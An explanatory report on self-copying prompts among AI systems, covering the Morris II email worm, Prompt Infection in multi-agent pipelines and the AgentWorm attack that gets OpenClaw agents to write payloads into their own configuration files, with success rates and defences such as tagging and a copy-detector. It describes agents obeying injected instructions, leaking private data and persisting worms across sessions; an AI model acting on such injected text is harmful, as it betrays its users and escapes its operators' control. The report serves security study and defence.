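# Self-copying prompts in AI systems: worms, infectious jailbreaks, contagious personas and memes

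## What an input-borne replicator is

A self-copying prompt is a text or image that makes an AI system pass a copy of it to other AI systems, where the copy does the same. Known cases include malicious instructions that email assistants forward to one another, images that switch off a model's refusals, chatbot characters that users carry from one conversation into the next, and ideas that AI agents persuade each other to adopt. In all these cases, the input spreads without any AI model moving or changing.

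An *input-borne replicator* is any text, image or other input that causes a system reading it to pass on a copy that can do the same. Such replicators can exist because of how language models read.

### How a language model reads its input

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities, stay the same throughout, and only the sequence differs from one conversation to another.

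That sequence usually opens with a system prompt, in which the developer sets out the model's role and rules. The user's messages follow, along with the model's earlier replies and any web page, email or file that the software has fetched. The context window is the maximum length of sequence the model can take in at once, and text outside it has no effect on the reply.

The model receives all of this as a single stream of tokens. Markers show where the system prompt ends and a web page begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from training examples to give some stretches more weight than others. With a database, by contrast, a programmer can send the command through one channel and a customer's name through another, and the database will then never run the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. Language models have no equivalent. Developers train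 them to disregard orders in fetched material, but this only makes the models less likely to follow such orders and doesn't rule it out.

Better markers would solve only part of the problem. If a user asks an assistant to deal with an email that reads "please send me the March figures", an assistant that ignores every instruction in the email can't help. It has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write instructions designed to pass that judgement. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for instructions that someone hides in material the model should only read as data.

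### Agents, and what outlasts a session

A chatbot that can only answer its user has no direct way of reaching another system, but an agent has several. An agent is a language model inside a program, often called a harness, that carries out the actions the model specifies, such as opening and writing files, running commands, and sending messages. The harness puts the results back into the context window and the model continues from there.

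When a session ends, the context window empties, and any text in it that was steering the model is lost. To outlast the session, a replicator must be stored outside the context window. One such place is a retrieval store, a searchable collection from which software fetches items that seem relevant to the current request and adds them to the model's input (a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). An email that an assistant files there today can reappear word for word in its context window next week without anyone resending it.

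Agents also keep files for themselves. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, used a small, typical setup modelled on OpenClaw, a popular harness for autonomous agents. Each agent lost its context after every session and had two files to carry information over. MEMORY.md started as an empty notebook that the agent could read and write with its tools. SOUL.md was an identity file that the agent could edit and that the harness loaded into the system prompt at every session. If an agent pastes a stranger's message into a file like SOUL.md, that incoming data becomes one of the agent's standing instructions.

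### What counts, and what does not

The definition has two conditions, and most prompt injections meet neither. A web page that tricks an assistant into leaking a password makes no copy of itself. An attacker who sends the same message to a thousand agents makes a thousand copies, but none of them was made because an agent read the message. A message that one assistant forwards and the next merely files doesn't qualify either, because the copying stops there. A case still counts if a person makes the copy, as long as the system's response to the input moved the person to do it.

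A host is an agent or chatbot session that has taken in a replicator and acts on it. A hop is one transmission from a host to a new one, and the infection rate is the share of exposed agents or sessions that become hosts.

Self-copying software is much older than self-copying prompts. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, usually by exploiting flaws in their software. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, came with a fixed set of attacks, and a worm like that stops spreading once people patch the flaws it exploits. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built at the University of Toronto that runs an openly available language model on captured machines and uses it to devise a new attack for each target. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it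 copied itself to 61.8% of the network on average and reached as many as seven generations.

Anthropic's report *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) considers malware that would carry a model's weights with it and run the model on cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the necessary steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence. The far larger GLM-5.2 completed the sequence in a simplified test, but it installed a small model on each device rather than a copy of itself, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

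Programs of this sort have to bring a model along, or at least a connection to one. An input-borne replicator does not, because the new host is already running a model and has the mailbox, files and permissions the replicator will use. It also does not need a software flaw in the ordinary sense, because the host was built to read text and act on it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes the same distinction. It uses self-replication to mean that an agent breaks into a machine, copies its own weights and harness there and gets the model running. It describes a self-copying prompt, of the kind that Morris II sent between email assistants, as "a different threat model from models copying themselves".

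GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, while a page of text takes up a few kilobytes. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that the expense of storing and running a current model makes its covert spread easy to detect, at least until hardware and algorithms improve. An extra paragraph in an email would not stand out for its size. Text can also spread faster, since it can take effect as soon as the next agent reads it. By Anthropic's estimate, which Tom's Hardware reports, a nine-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a working copy on a cheap TV box.

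But an input-borne replicator depends entirely on its host model. It can't spread through a model that refuses to copy it, and whoever runs the model can retrain it, replace it or add a warning to its system prompt. By contrast, Guan and colleagues stress that their worm uses no commercial AI service, so no company's refusals or rate limits can stop it.

### Four kinds of carried content

Most input-borne replicators carry something besides the means of copying themselves. Sorting them by this content gives one test that works for every case, which is to ask what must be present in a new host for it to count as infected. Other groupings are possible, and Papadopoulos and colleagues group earlier work by the method of replication.

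If the replicator carries a malicious payload, the host takes in an instruction to perform a particular action, such as deleting files or sending out its user's contacts, and treats it as something to carry out. If the replicator carries a jailbreak, the host doesn't have to perform any particular action, but it must fail to refuse, producing material that its training would otherwise have led it to withhold.

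A persona has infected a host when the host speaks as a character, with that character's name, manner or professed loyalties. A meme has infected a host when the host holds an idea and has the urge to pass it on. "Urge" here means that the host sends the idea to others without a fresh request from its user. The classification does not depend on whether anything in the model resembles wanting.

Memes differ a little from the other replicators because an idea can itself give an agent a reason to spread it. An agent that has taken up the cause of whale welfare, one of the ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, and thinks other agents should do the same, already has a reason to write to them. A payload that deletes files would work just as well without spreading, so its author has to add the copying separately. The difference is less clean in practice, since several of the ideas in that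 study also came with explicit orders to copy. Payloads can also spread by persuasion. The same researchers used friendly persuasion between agents to spread an instruction to run an unknown install script, which is a payload by the test above.

The choice of test also determines what an infection rate measures. In one experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea. In another, on chains of agents, the file had to reflect the replicator's content and probably lead the agent to spread it in its next session. An agent could pass the first test and fail the second if its file advocated the idea but was unlikely to make the agent spread it. Infection rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

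### Medium, copier and exactness

How a replicator spreads is a separate question from what it carries. The answer depends on the medium it travels through, what makes the copy, and how exact the copy must be.

The transmission medium is the channel between hosts. It can be email, a retrieval store, an album of images, shared memory, messages between agents, a public feed, or a human user who pastes text from one chat into another. The medium largely determines how many new hosts a copy can reach and how much unrelated material surrounds it on arrival.

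Something other than the prompt always makes the copy, which is easy to overlook because people usually say that the prompt copies itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish three ways this happens. First, a retrieval store or shared memory saves incoming text and images verbatim, so the architecture does the copying and no agent has to be persuaded. Second, an adversarial string, a run of characters that someone has tuned against a model, makes the model repeat it on reading but leaves the agent unable to do much else. Third, an agent that has adopted an idea writes it out for others of its own accord. People can also make the copies, as can ordinary scripts that overwrite a file when an agent runs them.

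How closely a copy must match the original depends on what makes the original effective. A tuned string may stop working if a few characters change, and a tuned image may stop working if its pixels change, but an argument can survive a complete rewording. Exact copying here means reproducing the original character for character or pixel for pixel.

Computer science has a standard model of exact self-copying in the quine, a program that prints its own source code. (The name honours the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.) The obvious way to write one fails. A print command that contains the whole program in quotation marks must also contain itself, with its own quotation marks and their contents, and so on without end. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, as in these two lines of the language Python:

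```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The variable `s` holds a template of the entire program with a gap marked by `%r`. The print command fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The output is the same two lines as the program, character for character.

Self-copying is much easier with a language model. The message is already in the model's context window, so it only needs to include a request to reproduce it in full. This works because the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, which lets the message serve as both. Papadopoulos and colleagues call such messages quine-like, with the self-copying instructions as the program and an agent following them as the execution. But a computer runs a quine the same way every time, while a model may shorten the text, improve it, leave out half of it or refuse to copy it, so each copy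 has only some probability of working.

### When a replicator grows and when it dies out

That probability enters a short calculation, which epidemiologists use in much the same form for diseases. Let *c* be the number of new agents that an infected host contacts, *p* the probability that a contact leads to infection, and *q* the probability that the copy in the new host still works, in the sense that it can infect others in turn. The average number of working infections that each host causes is then

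*R* = *c* × *p* × *q*

In an invented example with 6 contacts, an infection probability of 0.25 and a probability *q* = 0.9 that the copy still works, *R* is 6 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 1.35. Each generation is on average about a third larger than the one before, so the tenth generation after a single first host has about 20 hosts. If only 0.6 of the copies work and nothing else changes, *R* falls to 0.9 and the replicator dies out after reaching an average of ten hosts, including the first. The break-even point, *R* = 1, is at *q* = 2/3. More contacts can make up for bad copies. At *q* = 0.6, a seventh contact raises *R* to 1.05.

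Papadopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent rule of thumb. If the infection probability at each hop is *p*, a replicator will tend to spread exponentially once agents interact with more than 1/*p* others. Their *p* includes the quality of the copy, because they count a target as infected only if its files are likely to make it spread the replicator further. In the invented example, their *p* would be 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, which requires at least five contacts per agent, or 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which requires at least seven.

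The calculation assumes an early stage, when nearly every agent that a host contacts is uninfected. Later, more of those agents already have the replicator, so growth slows whatever *R* was at the start. The calculation also assumes that *c*, *p* and *q* stay the same from hop to hop, and that contacts are independent. Even then, *R* is only an average, so an outbreak that begins with a single host can die out by chance. With the favourable numbers above, this happens about 46 times in 100, mostly within the first few hops.

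Independence is probably the weakest of these assumptions for AI systems. People exposed to a virus have different immune systems, but a group of agents may well all run the same model under the same system prompt. If one agent accepts or refuses a message, the others are likely to do the same.

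## Morris II: a malicious payload spread by email assistants

In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (March 2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described a worm that consisted only of an email. They named it Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988, the first internet worm, and presented it as the first worm built to spread through generative AI applications. A revised version in January 2025 added a larger experiment and a detector. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the success rates below are mainly of historical interest. The design is less dated, and later researchers still compare their work with it.

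### One cycle of the worm

Morris II targets assistants that draft emails using material retrieved from a store of the user's past correspondence. The attacker only has to be able to email the user. They don't need to know which model the assistant runs, how the store works or what it contains.

Suppose the attacker emails Anna. Her assistant automatically files the email in her store, as it does with everything she sends or receives. An embedding model turns the email into a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists, which makes the store searchable.

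Some days later Ben writes to Anna, and she asks for a draft reply. The assistant compares the numbers for Ben's email with those for everything in the store and picks the closest matches, perhaps ten or twenty emails. If the attacker's email is among them, it goes into the model's context window with the others, after a request to use them as background. The model writes an ordinary reply to Ben. Then, following the attacker's instructions, it adds a full copy of those instructions and a list of private details from Anna's other emails, such as phone numbers and addresses. Anna sends the reply and Ben's assistant files it, so Ben's mailbox now contains the attacker's instructions, as Anna's did. The worm can also spread when Anna asks the assistant to write a new email or expand a short draft.

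Cohen and colleagues count Anna's mailbox as infected once the email is in the store. Under this report's definition, her assistant becomes a host only when it retrieves the email and acts on it, which may never happen.

The private details go to Ben, not to the attacker, because the prompt affects what the model writes but ordinary software determines where the email goes. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker would probably aim to embarrass users in front of their correspondents, or to spread spam and propaganda.

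### The three parts of the prompt

The revised paper divides the attacker's text into three parts. The jailbreak, *j*, is there to make the model treat what follows as orders. The copying instruction, *r*, tells the model to reproduce the text in its output. The payload, *m*, is the instruction to do something harmful, in this case to collect private data. In slightly simplified notation, a model *G* turns one email into the next like this:

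*G*(*a* ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *b*) → *a′* ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *d* ‖ *b′*

The sign ‖ means "followed by", *a* and *b* are harmless surrounding text, and *d* is the stolen data. Since *j*, *r* and *m* appear on both sides, the output can serve as the next input. The harmless text and the stolen data can differ at every hop.

Without the jailbreak, the model may read the rest as part of an old email and ignore it. Without the copying instruction, the text is an ordinary prompt injection, which leaks Anna's data to Ben but spreads no further. Without the payload, the text still spreads but does nothing else. The same applies to a copy that loses a part. If the model leaves out *r*, Ben's assistant may still leak his data to the next person, but it won't pass the worm on.

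### How often the worm got through

The first experiment used only 50 emails, taken from one author's account, with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro writing the replies. When the assistant retrieved more emails for each draft, the search was more likely to find the worm, but Gemini Pro was less likely to both copy the prompt and leak data. With 5 to 15 emails in the context, Gemini Pro did both every time the worm was there, but the search found the worm only 5% to 10% of the time. With 35 to 50 emails, the search found it in 65% to 100% of cases (retrieving 50 meant retrieving the whole store), but Gemini Pro did both in at most 30% of cases. The worm spread best at 20 to 30 emails, where Cohen and colleagues estimated that it would reach a new mailbox once in every two to five emails received.

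The revised version used a public collection of emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Each of 20 randomly chosen employees was given a store containing 50 sent emails, 50 received emails and the worm. Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 3,000 emails, a third of them from a subject line alone, a third by expanding a draft and a third as replies.

Cohen and colleagues measured the success rates of retrieval, copying and data theft. Retrieval succeeded if the worm was among the emails the search returned. Copying succeeded only if *j*, *r* and *m* appeared in the output character for character. Data theft succeeded if the output contained at least one private item from the context. The combined rate, which is the product of the three, was around 20% for replies and expanded drafts when the context held 20 emails. It was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the subject lines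 did not contain the word "Enron" and so matched the worm's opening text less well.

This 20% is the basis for the claim that Morris II compromises a new assistant about once in every five generated emails. It is an average over the emails an assistant writes once the worm is in its store, so it doesn't measure the chance that a stranger's email infects Anna. If those emails are independent, the chance that at least one contains a full copy is about 67% for five emails and about 99% for twenty. A copy leads to a new infection only if the recipient uses a similar assistant and doesn't already have the worm.

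The rate also depends on the mailbox being very small. With 20 emails in the context from a store of 101, a random email would be included about a fifth of the time. In an archive of 50,000 emails, its chance would be 0.04%. The worm's actual chance depends on how well it matches the query, but in a separate test the search picked it less often than a random draw would have. When the search returned 60% of the store, it included the worm in 57.1% of cases with Google's embedding model and 34.7% with a common alternative, compared with 60% for a random draw.

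The worm's opening text strongly affected how often the search retrieved it. When the search returned 70% of the store, it included the worm in 77.1% of cases if the worm began with the first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron, and in 19.5% if it began with a generic note of congratulations.

In the peer-reviewed version of 2025, Cohen and his co-authors rename the worm RAGworm and make a stronger claim. They report in the abstract that each client compromises 20 new ones within the first one to three days. At the earlier rate of one copy per five emails, a client would have to send about 100 AI-written emails within three days, which few people do, and at least 20 of the copies would have to go to people who did not yet have the worm.

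Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the worm survives repeated copying. They passed it through the 20 employees in 50 random orders. The model wrote an email for the first employee with the worm in its context, then wrote one for the second employee with the first email in its context, and so on for 20 hops. Up to the 11th hop, more than 90% of the outputs contained both an exact copy of the worm and stolen data. After that the rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on the number of other emails in the context.

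The results also depended on the model. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100% for all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by the end. Even that is an average loss of only about 2% per hop, if a failed copy ends its chain. However, the test did not include the search, because the researchers put the worm into the context themselves at every hop.

The stolen data was less reliable than the copies of the worm. In a test limited to extracting email addresses, 26% of the addresses in the output were not in the context when it held ten emails, rising to 37% when it held 100. A common error was making up an address from a person's name.

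### Which copy has to be exact

The worm is copied twice in each cycle. First, the store saves an exact copy, so the worm can remain in Anna's mailbox for as long as the store keeps it. That copy never leaves the mailbox, so the worm reaches Ben only if the model writes the text out again, and the model can make mistakes.

The scoring doesn't measure how bad a copying mistake has to be to stop the worm. A copy with one changed word scores zero, the same as no copy at all. Cohen and colleagues call their copying rate a lower bound because an altered copy may have the same effect. That seems plausible, since the prompt is ordinary English and models can follow a request in many wordings. In a sample output in the first version, Gemini Pro wrote out the instructions twice and left out an "and" the second time, a mistake unlikely to stop the worm.

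So the model's copy probably doesn't have to be exact, as long as all three parts still function. The paper did not measure how often altered copies work, or how much the wording could change over many hops before one of the parts failed.

One defence that Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024 was to rephrase everything the model writes so that no part of the output resembles the input. This should stop a replicator that depends on an exact string of characters. It is less certain to stop Morris II, because a good paraphrase would preserve the meaning of its instructions.

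### The image that the application forwards

The first version also includes a worm that spreads through a picture attached to an email. It targets an assistant that sorts incoming mail by using a model to decide whether each message is spam, needs a reply or should be forwarded. The researchers took a real advertising email from the drone maker DJI, which LLaVA, an openly available model that reads both images and text, had classified as spam. They made tiny changes to the pixels of the attached picture until LLaVA classified the email as "forward" instead. The application then forwarded the email, including the picture, to contacts that LLaVA had selected from recent correspondence.

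LLaVA outputs only a classification and some addresses, and the mail software copies the image file as it would any other attachment. Exact copying matters because the worm's effect depends on a pattern of pixel changes that a model would probably lose if it redrew the picture. The image worm is likely to be much more fragile than the text worm, which can tolerate some rewording when a model makes mistakes in copying it.

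The image worm doesn't need a retrieval store or have to wait for a suitable query, because the assistant forwards the email as soon as it has processed it. But it's harder to make, because the attacker needs access to the target model's internals or must tune the picture on another model and hope it also works on the target. In tests on ten pictures, the tuning also became less reliable as the text the model had to output grew longer.

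The picture can show almost anything. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024), Nassi mentioned spam, abuse material and propaganda.

The evidence on how the image worm spreads is thin. It comes from two experiments of 80 runs each, based on eight emails from one author's account. They measured only which contacts LLaVA selected. In the first, the order of the emails had a large effect. LLaVA selected the senders of the last five emails in more than half of the runs and those of the first three in fewer than 34%. In the second, the researchers replaced one of the eight emails with the advertisement itself, and LLaVA was no more likely to select its sender.

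### A detector that looks for copying

The revised paper proposes a detector called the Virtual Donkey, named after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. A worm's text must appear in both the model's input and its output, so the detector compares each email the model writes with every email in the context. It measures their overlap in three ways. One counts shared sequences of words, another finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and the third also gives credit for partial matches. A simple statistical classifier uses the highest score on each measure to determine whether to warn the user. The detector is fast and takes little compute because it needs no further call to a language model.

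Cohen and colleagues report that it caught every worm in their main test, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless emails. They also tested it on material outside its training data. The table gives the results at the default threshold and at one low enough to catch every worm in the test.

| Test material | Worms caught, default threshold | False alarms, default threshold | False alarms when catching every worm |
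|---|---|---|---|
| Same worm and email collection as in training | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload: speak as a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Payload: phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Payload: advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| 20 other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the default threshold, the detector works well on new payloads and jailbreaks, but less well on a different collection of emails. In four of the five new tests, catching every worm means flagging about half or more of the harmless emails. The perfect detection rate in the paper's abstract applies to the kind of worm and email that the detector was trained on.

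Even a 1.5% false-positive rate is high if worms are rare. If one in 10,000 generated emails carried a worm, the detector would raise about 150 false alarms for each real worm, and users would soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

Cohen and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who know about it and adapt. A worm that reworded itself at each hop would leave less overlap for the detector to find.

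They also discuss limiting what goes into the store, for instance to emails from known senders. This might well keep out the attacker's first message, but it would do less against later hops, because Ben receives the worm from Anna, whom he knows. A store that takes in no new messages would stop the text worm, but the assistant would then know nothing about recent correspondence.

### From the laboratory to a real mailbox

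Nobody has released Morris II. To avoid releasing it, the researchers tested it only on assistants they had built themselves. They reported the first version to Google, which classified their findings as intended behaviour in January 2024, but Google's AI red team later asked to meet them.

The researchers call Morris II a zero-click worm because the victim doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the application must still index, retrieve and process the message without anyone stepping in. A user who reads the draft before sending it would see a strange block of instructions and a list of private details. The instructions can be hidden, but the private details would still be visible.

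*AgentWorm* (2026), a paper on worms that persist in agents' configuration files, criticises Morris II for running in a toy sandbox and spreading over only a single hop. The sandbox criticism is fair. The single-hop criticism overlooks the 20-hop test in the revised Morris II paper, although that test assumed that retrieval would succeed.

Parts of the attack have worked outside the laboratory. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi and two co-authors, 2025) reported practical prompt attacks on assistants in production, and Google deployed dedicated mitigations in response. EchoLeak, a vulnerability from 2025, let a poisoned email extract sensitive data without any action by the user. However, such a leak does not require the prompt to copy itself, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* (August 2026) still describes Morris II as a demonstration of feasibility rather than a worm observed on public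 email systems.

The most serious doubt about Morris II is whether the search would retrieve its malicious text. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether natural questions would retrieve injected text from 11 standard collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, using a search that returned the five best matches. Without special preparation, the malicious text was never retrieved from any collection. They also report that Morris II's technique of opening with a company introduction had effectively no success in their setting. Morris II's one-in-five rate is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a large real mailbox.

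But Chang and colleagues also found a way past this barrier. An attacker who can guess what a user will ask can put a short string, tuned to match that question, in front of the malicious text. About ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval on most of the collections, and the tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question. The researchers tested the method only on search by embeddings, so a system that adds keyword search or re-ranks its results might resist it. The attacker also needs a good guess at which embedding model the target uses, since a string tuned on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's.

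Chang and colleagues then tested a self-copying phishing email on an agent that could search an Enron employee's mail and send messages. In the most effective version, the search returned the malicious email every time. With GPT-4o as the model, the agent sent out the phishing link in 84% of runs but the copying instructions in only 18%. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the figures were 74% and 64%. The researchers attributed the difference to GPT-4o's greater caution with openly suspicious text, such as the word "WORM". Retrieval no longer limited the spread, but GPT-4o usually left out the copying instructions, so most of the successful attacks on it were ordinary prompt injections that would have ended with the next recipient.

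Exact copying also matters when a worm relies on a tuned string. The experiment counted a copy as successful if the outgoing email contained the copying instructions, even if the string was missing. Without the string, the search in the next mailbox would almost never find the worm. The string's position can matter too. With most of the embedding models tested, the string still worked more than half the time when the researchers moved it elsewhere in the text. With OpenAI's, retrieval fell from 80% to almost nothing when they moved it from the beginning to position 20. Morris II has the model answer the email normally before adding the copy, so a worm like it would move the string away from the beginning at the first hop.

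## Prompt Infection and AgentWorm: malicious payloads passed between agents

A copy of Morris II stays in a mailbox until a search finds it. Agents that work together avoid this delay, because each one reads the previous one's output as soon as it arrives. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested a self-copying prompt in this setting, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long outdated.

### One document and a chain of agents

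The main experiment imitated an office pipeline. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page for the user and passed its answer to a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer, which refined it in turn. Only the first agent handled outside material directly.

The attacker hides a prompt in the document. The prompt has the same three parts as the Morris II text, plus a note that each agent can add information to. It can also give agents different jobs according to their tools.

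Stealing data takes at least three agents, none of which has all the access needed for the theft. The first reads the document and repeats the prompt. The second has access to a database, looks up personal records, writes them into the note and passes everything on. The third can run code and sends the note's contents to the attacker's server. Scams and malicious links are simpler, since the last agent only has to show the user a message. The prompt instructs that agent to leave out its copy of the prompt, so the user sees the link without any suspicious text around it.

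For comparison, Lee and Tiwari wrote a version that doesn't copy itself. It tells the first agent to say an instruction, which the second agent then receives as an order. They ran both versions with agents that see the full conversation history and with agents that see only part of what their predecessors wrote.

When agents shared a history, self-copying made little difference against GPT-4o. Attacks using scams, malicious links and manipulated content succeeded about 14% more often with the self-copying prompt than with the non-copying one, compared with 209% more often against GPT-3.5. For data theft in chains of more than three agents, the non-copying prompt did about 8% better on average. The researchers suggest that copying the prompt added another task to the agents' already complicated job.

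When agents saw only part of the message history, the self-copying version succeeded about 20% less often than when they saw all of it, because a single agent that failed to pass it on ended the chain. The version that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent, so self-copying helped most when agents saw the least of each other's messages.

The attack failed more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4o, though apparently not because GPT-3.5 recognised it. When the attack failed on GPT-4o, the model had usually ignored it (66% of cases, against 9% for GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5 more often did nothing, made an error or copied the prompt incompletely. The paper describes these percentages as shares of all attacks, but they are probably shares of the failures, since the attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o. Lee and Tiwari conclude that a more capable model can be more dangerous once an attacker controls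 it. In the later email test by Chang and colleagues, however, the more capable model copied the prompt less reliably.

### Getting remembered

A second experiment simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. The researchers overwrote one agent's system prompt, and the infection then spread through conversation. It reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in the town of 50. Infecting five times as many agents took a little over twice as long, as one would expect if each newly infected agent goes on to infect others.

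This worked only because the prompt also manipulated the agents' memory. Before speaking, each agent retrieved three memories, chosen for their relevance, recency and importance, and a language model rated the importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o rated the infectious prompt 1.94 on average, so the agents retrieved other memories instead, and the infection died out after three turns. When the researchers added a sentence asking the rating model for the top score, the average rose to 10 and the infection spread throughout the town.

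### Marking where a message came from

Lee and Tiwari's own defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message, so the next agent can tell that the message didn't come from the user. On its own it reduced the attack's success by only 5%. That isn't surprising, because agents in a pipeline have to act on each other's messages and can't tell from a name which ones to distrust.

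Marking, which inserts a special symbol to separate the user's text from the agents' text, stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari adapted the prompt to it, after which 76% got through. Combining defences worked better. Marking and tagging together stopped every attack, and tagging combined with an order never to modify the user's instructions let through 3%. However, all the attacks were handwritten, and they acknowledge that automatically generated ones can get past defences of this kind.

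More recent defenses rely less on wording. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured the success rate of 14 ways of injecting instructions into a system of six agents, and four changes to the system's architecture cut that rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. If a self-copying prompt infected a new agent in 4.2% of contacts, each infected agent would need about 24 contacts for the infection to keep growing.

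### The files that OpenClaw reloads

Prompt Infection is stored in messages and in any memory the agents keep of them. In March, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) presented a worm in *ClawWorm*, which they later renamed AgentWorm. This worm gets agents to write it into their own configuration.

AgentWorm targets OpenClaw, the agent harness on which Papadopoulos and colleagues modelled their test setup. People run OpenClaw on their own machines and talk to it through apps such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack. Zhang and colleagues report more than 40,000 active instances.

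Besides SOUL.md, each agent has a file called AGENTS.md, which contains its operating instructions. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the software also loads this file into the system prompt in every session. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that the agent doesn't decide whether to read such files, because their text is already in the prompt when the model starts. The agent can also edit AGENTS.md with the same tools it uses for any other file.

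OpenClaw has few default safeguards to stop such an edit from affecting the user's computer. It runs shell commands without asking for approval unless configured otherwise, which its security documentation describes as intentional for an assistant with one trusted user. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the agent typically has the same privileges as that user and that its main session runs outside any sandbox unless someone changes the settings.

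Agents can also learn new tasks from skills, which are folders containing a file of instructions called SKILL.md. Users share skills through a marketplace called ClawHub, which scans them for malware but doesn't require anyone to review them. Criminals have already spread ordinary malware through skills. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a Trend Micro report on OpenClaw skills that distributed Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

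### From one agent to the next

AgentWorm's cycle has three stages. First, an infected agent persuades another to add supposed setup steps to its own AGENTS.md. These put the payload in the list of startup tasks and add a rule to send the worm along with replies in shared channels. Second, the harness loads the file at the next session, and the agent carries out the payload. Third, the agent follows the rule and sends the worm to whoever is in the channel.

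The paper includes a trace of three agents, Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice, already infected, welcomes Bob to a group and gives him the steps. Bob edits his file 25 seconds later. When Carol joins the group, Bob sends her the same steps, less than two minutes after he received them. In his recorded reasoning, Bob treats the edit as an ordinary setup task.

The worm can spread by three routes. On the direct route, the infected agent writes the instructions in the conversation. On the link route, it shares a link to a web page that contains them. On the skill route, it recommends a skill whose setup instructions tell the agent to add the payload to AGENTS.md. The researchers combined each route with three payloads. One collected information about the computer, one wasted computing power, and one fetched further orders from a page that the attacker could change at any time.

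The experiment consisted of 1,800 trials, with 50 of each combination on four models. A trial succeeded only if the payload got into the file, ran after a restart and appeared in the agent's next reply to a harmless message.

| Route | MiniMax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | 96% | 71% | 39% | 31% | 59% |
| Web link | 66% | 73% | 39% | 37% | 54% |
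| Installed skill | 91% | 89% | 90% | 53% | 81% |
| All routes | 84% | 78% | 56% | 40% | 64.5% |

The current version of the paper adds a fifth model, for 2,250 trials in total, and reports an overall rate of 63%. A smaller test used a different harness, Hermes Agent, which scans skills. The harness blocked the original skill, but an adapted version infected agents in 57% of trials.

The route mattered a lot for GLM-5, which usually resisted instructions that arrived in a message or from a web page but followed nearly all of those in a skill. The payload also mattered, although Zhang and colleagues claim that it didn't. Payloads that collected information succeeded in 71% of trials, while those that fetched orders from the attacker's page succeeded in 59%. With 600 trials each, that gap is too large to attribute to chance. For GLM-5 on the direct route, the success rates were 62% and 16%.

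The overall rate understates how well the worm spreads, because an agent can pass it on without carrying out the payload. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the worm into its file in 65% of trials and sent it on in 55%, but ran the payload in only 48%, because it often refused the command after the restart. The paper calls such agents asymptomatic carriers. Across the four models, the agent sent the worm on in about 76% of trials.

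### A message and a file

A message disappears with the context, so each agent in Prompt Infection's pipeline had one chance to pass the prompt on. When agents saw only part of the message history, the first failure broke the chain. In the town, a host stayed infectious only while the prompt kept ranking among the three retrieved memories.

Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the worm was still in AGENTS.md after every restart. The agents ran the payload again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

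A payload saved in a file raises the reproduction number *R* by giving each infected agent more contacts. Suppose an infected agent meets one new agent per session and infects it 64.5% of the time. *R* is 0.645 if the infection lasts one session, so the worm dies out, but about 3.2 if it lasts five. A worm saved in a file can therefore keep spreading in a sparse network where one carried only by a message would die out.

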